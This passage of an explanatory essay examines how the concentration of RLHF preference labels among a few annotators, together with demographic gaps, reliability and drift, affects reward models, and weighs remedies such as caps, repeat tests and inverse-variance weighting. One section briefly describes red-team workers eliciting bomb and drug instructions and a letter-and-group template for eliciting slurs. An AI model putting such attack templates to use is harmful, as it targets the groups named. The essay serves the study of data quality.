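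| Reward model | Average accuracy over seven countries | Lowest | Highest | Average after training on the country's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | Mexico, 51.6% | South Africa, 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | Mexico, 51.6% | Canada, 68.8% | 62.9% |

Both models predicted Mexican participants' preferences barely better than chance. Training on Mexican data raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy for this group to 60.9%, but raised the Tülu 3 model's to only 52.2%, so a lack of Mexican annotators may not fully explain the poor predictions.

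In these results, a country's score may depend on as few as three or four people, because Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and kept 15% of each country's participants for testing. They also left out the United States and Britain, because they treated those countries as the majority view. Without scores for those two, nobody can tell whether the models do worse in other countries or whether PRISM's comparisons, many of them about controversial subjects, are hard to predict everywhere.

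Their figures also suggest that much of the disagreement doesn't come from differences between countries. After further training on a country's preferences, the OpenAssistant model chose correctly on 27% of the pairs it had got wrong before. This alone should have raised its average accuracy by about 11 points, but accuracy rose by only 3.6, so the model must have started to fail on many pairs it used to get right. If people in a country shared a clear preference that the original model lacked, the training should have caused fewer new errors. Individual taste and inconsistent ratings are more likely explanations for the disagreement on many of these pairs.

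*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open reward models with American opinion polls and with PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who had given each answer. A perfect match would be 1. Against PRISM's participants as a whole, the models ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. In the polls, the models differed much less in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

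If each reward model had mainly learned the quirks of its own few annotators, different models should have matched different groups best. Their agreement suggests a shared cause, though three of the seven came from OpenAssistant and may share training data. The measure could also explain part of the pattern. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, which match a group with evenly divided opinions better than a group whose members mostly agree. Yang doesn't know who labelled the models' training data, so the results can't show that any group matched poorly because it was missing from the annotators.

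Verhoeven and colleagues found a clearer gap in Community Alignment, where the model failed to predict what less educated people prefer. The pool of about 770 people wasn't small, but most of them had more education than this group.

But demographic gaps don't appear everywhere. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three language models label text for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, and compared the results with labels from people of known gender, race and education. The models' agreement with any group stayed between 46% and 55%, and the group they agreed with more often changed from one dataset to the next. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than their demographics did. The study tested language models as labellers rather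 than reward models, and it used only two categories for each characteristic, such as white and non-white, which could hide larger differences within them.

Two studies suggest that the choice of annotators can affect the finished language model as well. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that models trained on different social groups' preferences behaved differently. In a blind test for *PLURAL* (2026), people in India, Japan and Brazil preferred a model trained on a global dataset about values to the original model with a probability of 0.66. The probability was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the preference could be due to chance.

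Most standard tests of reward models assume that everybody has the same preferences, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes, so they are unlikely to reveal any of these gaps. MultiPref has four labels for every pair, but much of the information about how annotators differ is lost in ordinary use. *ResponseRank* tested its models against the majority vote and ignored ties, which made up 26% of the labels. If three of the four annotators choose one answer, a model that predicts that answer gets full marks for the pair, although it is wrong about the fourth annotator. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that combining labels this way during training rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when annotators are divided as when they agree.

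### Limits that more annotators would not remove

People in a broader pool can express their preferences only by choosing among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed how much this matters. They surveyed 15,000 people, representative of the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to each everyday chatbot request. Researchers had written or edited three of the answers to reflect different values, for example a religious, a secular and a balanced reply to a grieving person.

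People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values, so an annotator who wanted such an answer would usually have had no way to show it.

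To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues replaced the annotators with an AI judge that always chose the answer closer to one particular value. Language models trained on its choices barely moved towards that value when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. When the researchers had one model write deliberately varied answers, the trained models were closer to that value than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. More diverse annotators would have had the same narrow range of ordinary samples to choose from.

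Differences can also come from the language model underlying the reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored the same material inconsistently across languages. One built on a Chinese company's model was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while those built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The researchers suspect the cause is the pretraining text, which annotators don't work on.

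Even with a perfectly representative pool of annotators, an ordinary reward model is limited because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Suppose that people choose between two replies to a grieving person, one of them religious, and that 60% of people choose the religious reply 90% of the time, while the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the religious reply is right 62% of the time, and no single ranking can do better. A model that had information about which group each person belonged to could be right 86% of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves the general form of this result, and adds that a model that learns each rater's preferences separately cannot extend them to people outside its set of raters.

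### When matching the public is not the aim

Developers may want a reward model to reflect their own standard, for example about medical advice or when to refuse a request, rather than predict the public's preferences. A small team is then an advantage, because they want annotators to apply that standard consistently. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because it made close communication easier. They wrote that they aimed to show that a model can be aligned to a particular group of people for a particular purpose, and didn't claim that their contractors were the right source of preferences.

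OpenAI took this approach to labelling. Its researchers screened contractors partly by whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. They also had contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. For a team like this, the right test of the reward model is whether it predicts the choices of other people trained to the same standard, and the five-group experiment measured roughly that.

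The public's average preference may also be the wrong target. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may prefer things that harm others or are bad for themselves, such as chatbots that act like humans.

A strict labelling standard may help reward models predict what people like. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators follow a detailed protocol that included checking facts with a search engine. They then used language models to extend this work to 26 million preference pairs. One of the resulting reward models, with eight billion parameters, scored 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences, while the best earlier open reward model they tested scored 64.2%. Based on their experiments, they attribute the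 improvement to the protocol and the human labels as well as the amount of data. But they didn't compare a small team with a large one, and a high average on this benchmark could still hide gaps between groups.

The argument for a chosen standard is weakest where the standard leaves a decision to the annotator. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI's instructions asked contractors which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and told them to use their best judgement. Contractors therefore judged those cases by their own tastes, so their number and how much they had in common mattered again.

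## Do the most prolific annotators label better or worse than the rest?

A small team that stays is cheaper to train, and if practice improves judgement, the annotators who do the most work may also label best. But people can get through a lot of work by taking little care over each task. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't report whether their busiest annotators labelled better than the others, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

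### The case for a small practised team

Nakano and colleagues trained and checked WebGPT's contractors closely, and agreement on the shared set of about 100 comparisons was fairly high. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. If one person called a pair equal and another picked a winner, this counted as half an agreement, so two people answering at random would score a little over 50%.

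The contractors agreed with one another about as often as with the researchers, which suggests that the training worked. If they had settled on their own reading of the instructions, they should have agreed with one another more often.

Boredom could undo the benefit of practice. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) looked for a decline in quality among Mechanical Turk workers who had repeated one task for weeks or months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether those questions and answers were correct. In each dataset the most active 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks. The top 1% of the image describers averaged 5,455 tasks each, or about 45 eight-hour days of work.

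In this study, accuracy hardly declined among people who did at least 100 tasks. Between the start and end of their work, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

Workers' accuracy changed so little that their first few tasks predicted how well they would do later. Among workers who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be as accurate as the average. A developer could use these predictions to find good workers early and give them most of the work.

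Workers' accuracy might have been steady only because they did the minimum needed for payment. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers answer 676,628 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase described part of a picture. The researchers hid test questions among them, randomly assigned workers a pass mark of 96% or 70%, and showed half of the workers their running score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the pass mark nor the visible score had a significant effect on it.

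The pass mark did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who were held to a 96% pass mark and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Almost everyone with a 70% pass mark and a visible score carried on. Because weaker workers leave, a strict, visible standard can mean that workers who label more also label better.

These tasks had answers that almost everybody would accept, such as whether "the zebras have stripes" describes a picture. Choosing the better of two pieces of advice is much less clear-cut. The comparison over time also left out people who did fewer than 100 tasks, so it shows that prolific workers maintained their quality, but not that they were better than occasional ones.

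More recent projects have also relied on practised teams. *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese by Wen, Lou and colleagues, used 29 professional annotators and several stages of review. Its effective number of annotators is therefore at most 29.

Anthropic selected workers based on their conversations, without checking which responses they preferred. When Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 of the workers' comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. About 20 people had supplied most of the data when Anthropic screened its workers, so this figure probably describes mainly the most prolific workers.

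The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the examples were unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the whole test set. The gap from WebGPT's 74% is still probably real. Anthropic had already dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier. But the two projects also used different tasks, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the improvement came from training.

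### Agreement measures consistency

An agreement rate can be converted into an accuracy rate under strong assumptions. Suppose each of two annotators picks the better answer with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each annotator is right 84% of the time, while 63% implies 75%. Errors shrink any real preference in the data by a factor of 2q − 1, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows as 1/(2q − 1)². By the same formula, (2q − 1)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one, which is 0.46 at 73% agreement and 0.26 at 63%. One label from the first team is therefore about as useful for detecting a preference as 1.8 labels from the second.

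These calculations fail if annotators make the same mistakes. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, even if the longer answer is better in only half the pairs. Anthropic's workers may have shared such a mistake. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. If most of them ignored broken links, comparing their labels would not have exposed the problem.

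Workers can also agree with each other because they lack the same knowledge. In Anthropic's red-team study, some workers asked models how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, then had to choose the more harmful of two answers. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers understood enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Two workers who did not might both choose the answer that sounds more technical.

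Hiring can also raise agreement before any labelling begins. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate, for example, reflects OpenAI's screening as well as their skill.

Labels can still be useful when agreement is low. Anthropic trained its largest reward model only to predict workers' choices, yet the model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because one-off errors cancel out when a model learns from many labels. The model also chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another research group had reported an average human score of 75%.

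Errors that many workers share don't cancel out. On three test questions, the reward model confidently scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. In one case, the bad answer gave several false numbers in explaining the American presidential election. Workers who didn't check facts could have caused this. But Bai and colleagues point out that researchers wrote the bad answer, while the reward model was trained only on text written by models, so the answer may also have been unlike its training data.

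### When low effort produces high volume

Annotators can become prolific by hurrying. Ganguli and colleagues found that some red-team workers reused a template that asked the model for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce many attacks with hardly any thought. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so a template that tripled their speed would also triple their hourly earnings.

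The study doesn't report how many template attacks there were or whether the 50 most active workers wrote them. Any worker who used the shortcut would have moved up the ranking, because workers were ranked by how many attacks they wrote, regardless of the care they took.

The damage from a worker reusing one template depends on their share of the data. A worker who supplied 0.05% of the 17,739 attacks behind Anthropic's harmlessness reward model would have contributed about nine, which would hardly affect the model even if they all came from one template. At 5%, the template would account for almost 890 attacks, and the model would train on the same request hundreds of times instead of on varied ones. A random train-test split would hide the problem because the test set would contain the template too.

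Amazon's ratings did not reliably exclude careless workers. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021), Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues tested 564 American workers who had the platform's Masters qualification, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. About 22% failed at least one of three attention checks. Anthropic had also begun by inviting workers with the Masters qualification.

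A given share of random labels does the same damage on average whether one worker or a hundred produced them, but concentration makes that share less predictable. Suppose each worker has a 22% chance of being careless throughout. If 2,000 workers supply 0.05% of the labels each, the careless share will almost always be between 20% and 24%. If 20 workers supply 5% each, it will typically vary by nine points either way, and about one time in seven at least seven of the 20 will be careless. A careless prolific worker may also ruin all the data on one subject, if that person both wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

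Workers can also pass the work to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise research abstracts had used one. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier trained to detect machine-written text. Because the task was writing, the figure applies more directly to workers who write prompts or example answers than to those who choose between two responses. The study was also small and done within months of ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is now.

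A worker with 12,000 comparisons to make has more reason to set up a chatbot to do them than a worker with 12. If one worker did this for 5% of the data, their choice of chatbot and instructions would determine those labels, and the reward model would partly learn the chatbot's preferences. A worker who labelled only 0.05% would have a negligible effect. But spreading the work among many small contributors would not help if many of them used the same chatbot, because its preferences would recur across their labels.

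A large share of the labels would also give more influence to anyone who deliberately set out to corrupt the data.

### Do annotators change as they go on?

Workers can remain accurate while their writing becomes less varied. In the study by Hata and colleagues, the share of distinct two-word phrases fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in image descriptions between the start and end of workers' time on the task, and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions and answers. Most people's writing changed only a little, but about 7% of describers and 2% of question writers ended up repeating generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. Their work was still accurate, so a check for correctness would not have caught the repetition.

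If a prolific annotator also writes prompts, repetition narrows the training data. Anthropic discouraged repetition, but that may have created another problem. Bai and colleagues suspected that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. They also thought the quality of the work had probably improved during the project, but didn't measure either change.

Distressing work could also shift annotators' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect any such shift to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. It could begin when annotators move from safety labelling to comparing ordinary answers, or when the comparisons themselves deal with abuse or suicide.

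The proposal matters for concentration because the people who supply the most labels also have the most exposure. Anthropic's 50 or so most active red-team workers made about 620 attacks each. Suppose that a worker's judgement shifts after 200 attacks and that only these workers passed that number. About 15% of the workforce would be affected, but the attacks they made after the shift would be about 54% of the total. If all 324 workers had shared the attacks equally, each would have made about 120 and nobody would have reached 200.

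If affected workers became 10 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the pooled rate would rise by more than five points.

The idea remains a hypothesis. Anthropic's red-team workers said they enjoyed the task and did not report strong negative emotions, although people who found it distressing may have left early or not answered the surveys. Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy stayed steady, which also suggests that repetition alone doesn't make judgement worse, but their workers were looking at ordinary pictures.

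Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say a test of the hypothesis would need a code for each annotator and the time of each label. Researchers could then check whether preferences drift within a session, and whether many people's preferences change together after a policy update or a surge of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Outsiders can't test its most direct prediction, that a preference for approving answers rises with exposure, because only the companies know what each person has seen. Routine agreement checks could miss the problem if many people's judgement shifted together.

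### How much does reliability vary?

MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which allows researchers to estimate each annotator's reliability. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. They start with a guess at the true preferences, estimate how often each annotator gives the right label, and then revise the guess, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They repeat these steps until the estimates settle. An annotator's score is the average of three probabilities: choosing the first answer when it is truly preferred, choosing the second when that one is truly preferred, and calling a tie when there is one.

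An annotator whose labels are unrelated to the true preference scores exactly one third, whatever their labelling habits. An annotator who always picks a side, and never the wrong one, scores at most two-thirds because they miss every tie. A middling score can therefore belong to a careful annotator who always picks a side. This matters in MultiPref, where the method classes 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counts equally.

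The 227 annotators had an average reliability score of 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The few scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people with very few labels. If a person's true score were 0.65 and the true preferences were known, an estimate from ten labels would have a standard error of about 0.15, so scores below 0.4 would occasionally occur by chance. With 184 labels, the average in MultiPref, it would be about 0.035. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that occasional annotators judge badly. The published results also don't show whether reliability rises with volume among people with enough labels to measure it.

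For HelpSteer2, the scores run from 0.479 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.617. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators differ considerably even in a small, curated group. But the six scores are for positions in each item's list of ratings, which may not correspond to six people. The positions also differ in other ways, such as how high the ratings are and how far apart the two answers' scores tend to be, but these differences can arise for reasons unrelated to the people. For example, if a sixth person rated an item only when the first five disagreed, the sixth position would contain mostly difficult items.

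Reliability scores measure how well a person's labels match the inferred consensus, so someone with unusual but consistent taste scores low. Researchers also can't calculate these scores for comparisons with only one label, and most comparisons in the early projects had only one.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings with that same person's other ratings, which doesn't require a consensus. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

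The wording also affected the whole group. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and collecting more ratings of the same two prompts would not remove that gap.

The paper's headline figures are higher. For the median annotator, 36.7% of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56.4% in PRISM had ratings at least 15 points apart. Both figures probably overstate inconsistency. The PluriHarms figure includes four pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. PRISM pairs were matched by the similarity of their prompts, so a person who gave different ratings to two different answers to the same question could count as inconsistent. Of 136 inconsistent pairs examined more closely, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers.

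The 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer from the same model twice are better evidence. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Even these examples may exaggerate the problem for preference comparisons, because a generous or irritable mood affects the ratings of both answers and so largely cancels out.

Annotators' consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of unreliable people. Ghafouri and colleagues measured it by dividing the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person rated prompts on one theme no more consistently than unrelated prompts. Most people had average ratios below 1.

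In PluriHarms's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about 51% of the variance in the ratio that the model's fixed factors left unexplained, while differences between annotators accounted for about 11%. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost nothing. The model did not include the number of labels each person supplied, so the results don't show whether prolific annotators are more consistent. They do suggest that the same person can judge one subject consistently and another erratically, so a prolific annotator may be reliable on only part of the data.

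Selecting annotators for consistency can also shift the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. A developer who kept only the consistent annotators would therefore get a stricter standard of harm.

### What volume predicts

The more an annotator labels, the more precisely a developer can measure the quality of their work, but volume alone is a poor guide to that quality. Workers who stay when they can see a strict pass mark are likely to be good, whereas a high count may be a sign of haste when pay depends on the number of tasks and nobody checks the work.

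Even if prolific annotators label more accurately than the rest, their accuracy would reduce the error from random noise but not the error from having a small team. For a trait such as a preference for long answers, the small size of WebGPT's team would alone cause a typical error of at least 2.6 points at the illustrative ρ of 0.05. Random noise in the roughly 16,000 comparisons used to train its reward model would add only about 0.4 points.

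For a kind of prompt with fewer than about 370 comparisons, random noise would be the larger source of error, and the 1.8-fold advantage of a more consistent team would matter a good deal. It would also matter on questions that competent people answer the same way, because annotators then differ little. Checking whether a source supports a claim, which took up much of WebGPT's comparison task, is probably closer to such questions than choosing the kinder reply to a grieving person.

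## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A small team's labels can be accurate and still misrepresent what people in general prefer. To avoid this, a developer can spread the work over more people during collection or correct for the concentration later. Spreading the work is more dependable, because no later calculation can recover the preferences of people who never labelled anything. It also costs more, because the developer must find, train and check every additional annotator.

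### Capping each person's share

The most direct remedy is to cap the share of labels that any one person may supply. With a cap of 2%, each person's squared share is at most 0.02 times their share. The shares add up to 1, so the squared shares add up to at most 0.02. The effective number of annotators is 1 divided by that sum, so it is at least 50. It is usually higher, because many people stop before they reach the cap.

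Some projects have used looser caps. In *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023), no Mechanical Turk worker could label more than 20% of the tweets in a task. Two workers labelled each tweet, so the cap let one person supply up to a tenth of the labels and guaranteed an effective number of only 10. For *TWEET-FID* (2022), a dataset of tweets about food poisoning, researchers released the work in eight batches and allowed each worker at most ten tasks per batch, so nobody could do more than 80.

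How hard it is to cap each worker's share depends on how many people are willing to do the rest of the work. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data, an average of 4% each. A 2% cap would have cut their share to 40%, and everyone else would have had to do 60% of the work instead of 20%. Under the same cap, WebGPT's 56 contractors would have had to share the work almost equally. In the red-team data, the 50 most active workers averaged 1.6%, so the cap would have affected only the few who did more than 2%.

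Capping each worker's share also means training more people. WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, and each contractor needed about 17 hours for the shared comparisons that OpenAI used to monitor agreement. Those shared comparisons would take 50 people about 830 hours, or 23% of the time spent on the main work, and would take 500 people more than twice as long as the main work. Caps therefore add much less work for tasks that people can learn in a few minutes.

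Supervision is another reason to keep a team small. *VQA Therapy* (2023), a study of differences in people's answers to questions about images, hired only 20 workers because fewer people are easier to track, and trained them one-to-one by video call. To prevent workers from contributing too little, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) split a $200 bonus among those who submitted at least seven tasks. A project can combine a minimum with a cap to avoid both very heavy contributors and people who leave before anyone can judge their work.

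A cap on each worker's share of the whole dataset still lets one person write and judge every prompt about gardening. Developers can prevent this by applying the cap to each subject separately, but if only ten qualified chemists are available, no cap below 10% is possible for chemistry.

Unlike a cap, quotas change the mix of people in the pool by reserving places for particular groups. They matter most when the groups' preferences differ. But recruiting a group deliberately may not be enough, since predictions for less educated people in Community Alignment were still poor.

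### Overlap and hourly pay

Developers can also have several people label the same items. If k people label a fraction f of the comparisons, the project needs f × (k − 1) extra labels per comparison. OpenAI's 2019 experiments had five people answer each query in a 5% sample, which required 20% more labels. The overlap shows developers how often people disagree and on which kinds of prompt. When annotators write their own prompts, the only way to separate the effect of the judge's taste from that of the subject is to have a second person judge a sample of the prompts. When the prompts come from elsewhere, assigning them to annotators at random costs almost nothing, and any large difference between two people's average choices then reflects the people rather than their prompts.

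Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but not the reward for working long hours, and it didn't prevent concentration in WebGPT. A published hourly rate may also be calculated from pay per task. *VQA Therapy* paid its 20 workers $0.40 per task and reported this as $9.64 an hour, based on the median time of 2.49 minutes, so someone who worked twice as fast would have earned twice as much an hour.

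For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of websites' restrictions on collecting data for AI, 14 crowdworkers earned roughly $25 to $30 an hour. The researchers paid $6,972 for 14,228 rows, or 49 cents a row. They checked in with the workers daily and reviewed their work after every 100 to 200 annotations, which is practical with 14 people but would be hard with 500.

### Checking annotators without a right answer

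Large pools make quality control harder because there is often no correct label to check against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how many labels a developer would have to check to judge one annotator. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and guesses the rest. They calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve, even one that used the true share of people who prefer each answer. On three of four preference datasets, reducing this error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer was clearly better in most of its pairs, and guesses are harder to tell from honest opinions when people are almost evenly split.

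An annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons a week would therefore need a few hundred expert checks every week. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that could afford that many checks could hire the experts to label the data instead.

They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. The expected rate of agreement is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If δ is 0.1, someone who never guesses will agree with their earlier choice 95% of the time, and someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons will do so 86% of the time. With 100 repeated comparisons and a pass mark of 91, the test would wrongly pass about 9% of the second kind of annotator and wrongly fail about 3% of the first.

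This test compares each person only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise unusual taste. But it misses some poor work. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass, and so will one who gets the same verdict twice from a chatbot.

The test also suits small teams better, because each annotator needs about the same number of repeats however much they label. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons by 20 people, 100 repeats each would add 20% to the work. With 500 people, each would make only 20 comparisons, too few for the test to work.

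In large pools, developers can look for careless work across many people instead of measuring each person precisely. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues mixed attention tests into a training phase, and main collection for a queue of work could begin only once annotators had passed at least 85% of the tests. They then asked for a written reason for 28% of the choices, and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or whom they suspected of copying text or using AI to write their reasons.

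### Paying for quality

Developers who can measure quality can also tie pay to it. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold with pay proportional to measured quality, assuming that annotators know the rule when they choose how much effort to make. They calculate each scheme's loss relative to an ideal case in which the company can see quality perfectly. When the company checks n labels per annotator, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Checking four times as many labels therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay and to a little under half with a bonus. Real annotators may respond differently from those in the model. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, for instance, a strict pass mark made weaker workers leave but didn't make anyone's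 work more accurate.

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers correlate with other people's, so it doesn't need known correct answers. In existing schemes, honesty earns the highest expected score. But as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, people may not value money in proportion to the amount, and companies usually prefer other payment rules, such as a bonus above a threshold. Honesty may not pay best under those conditions, and the paper finds that no existing scheme avoids this problem without strong assumptions. Peer prediction also needs people to label some of the same items. If most of a person's peers are the same few prolific annotators, it could reward copying those annotators' habits.

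A prolific annotator might also misreport deliberately to steer the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that payments to discourage this are often impractical, and proposes a training method that limits the benefit of misreporting without them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), stronger protection against strategic answers somewhat reduces the quality of the final model.

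### Testing on people the model has not seen

After collecting the labels, a developer can test whether the reward model depends on particular annotators. Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator appear in both the training and test sets. They also recommend testing on new annotators during collection, when the developer can still change the pool.

Testing a reward model on labellers excluded from its training data is hard when a few people did most of the work. A test set drawn from minor contributors may hold too few comparisons to be useful. With 100 comparisons and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the test would easily miss the 2.8-point drop that OpenAI found for unseen contractors. Holding out one prolific person's work instead may shrink the training set by a quarter. OpenAI's five-group test avoided this choice, but it requires training five reward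 models, and the groups can't be equal if anyone did more than a fifth of the work.

A second test measures one person's influence on the scores. The developer retrains the reward model several times, each time leaving out the labels of a different one of the most prolific annotators, and scores the same set of answers with every version. Training on less data also changes a model, so the developer should compare each version with a model trained after removing the same number of comparisons at random. In the earlier example, one annotator with 24% of the labels caused the reward model to score longer answers 0.29 higher. Removing that person's labels would eliminate the gap, while removing 24% of the comparisons at random would leave it at about 0.29.

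This test can understate the problem when several prolific annotators share a habit. If two people who each gave 12% of the labels had caused the same gap, removing either one would still leave a gap of 0.16. Removing pairs of annotators would reveal this, but the number of models to train grows quickly.

### Weighting people by how much they labelled

If the tests reveal a problem, the developer can reduce the weight of prolific annotators during training. One natural choice is to give each person the weight that makes the combined estimate as precise as possible. Under the random-effects model used earlier, the average of one annotator's n labels has variance

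σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The most precise way to combine independent averages is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so an annotator's weight should be proportional to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The developer multiplies the loss for each comparison by 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of labels from the person who labelled it. When ρ is zero, each person's total weight equals their number of labels, as in ordinary training. When ρ is positive, the total grows more and more slowly as n increases and never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05.

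| ρ | Weight of someone with 10 labels | Weight of someone with 1,000 labels | Ratio between the two people | Weight of one label from the first person relative to one from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 53 |

Suppose the annotator with 24% of the labels supplied 2,400 of 10,000, and 76 others supplied 100 each. With ρ at 0.05, the weights reduce this annotator's influence from 24% to 1.5%, and the score gap between long and short answers from 0.29 to 0.02. If workers within each tier of Anthropic's red-team data did equal amounts of work, the same weights would raise the dataset's effective sample size for an overall average from about 1,490 to about 4,250.

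The formula comes from the statistics of medical trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as everyone at one practice, to the same treatment. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* fits preference data better because preferences are yes-or-no choices. It weights each cluster by the inverse variance of its log-odds, the scale that reward models use for scores. If people choose each answer about half the time, the relative weights match those in the table.

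Weights can't fully make up for having too few people. Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006), in *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, simulated trials in which 20% of the clusters supplied 80% of the patients. One trial with ten clusters per treatment and a ρ of 0.02 needed 629 patients per treatment when the clusters were equal in size. It needed 1,731 to have the same chance of detecting an effect when they were uneven, even though the analysis allowed for differences between clusters.

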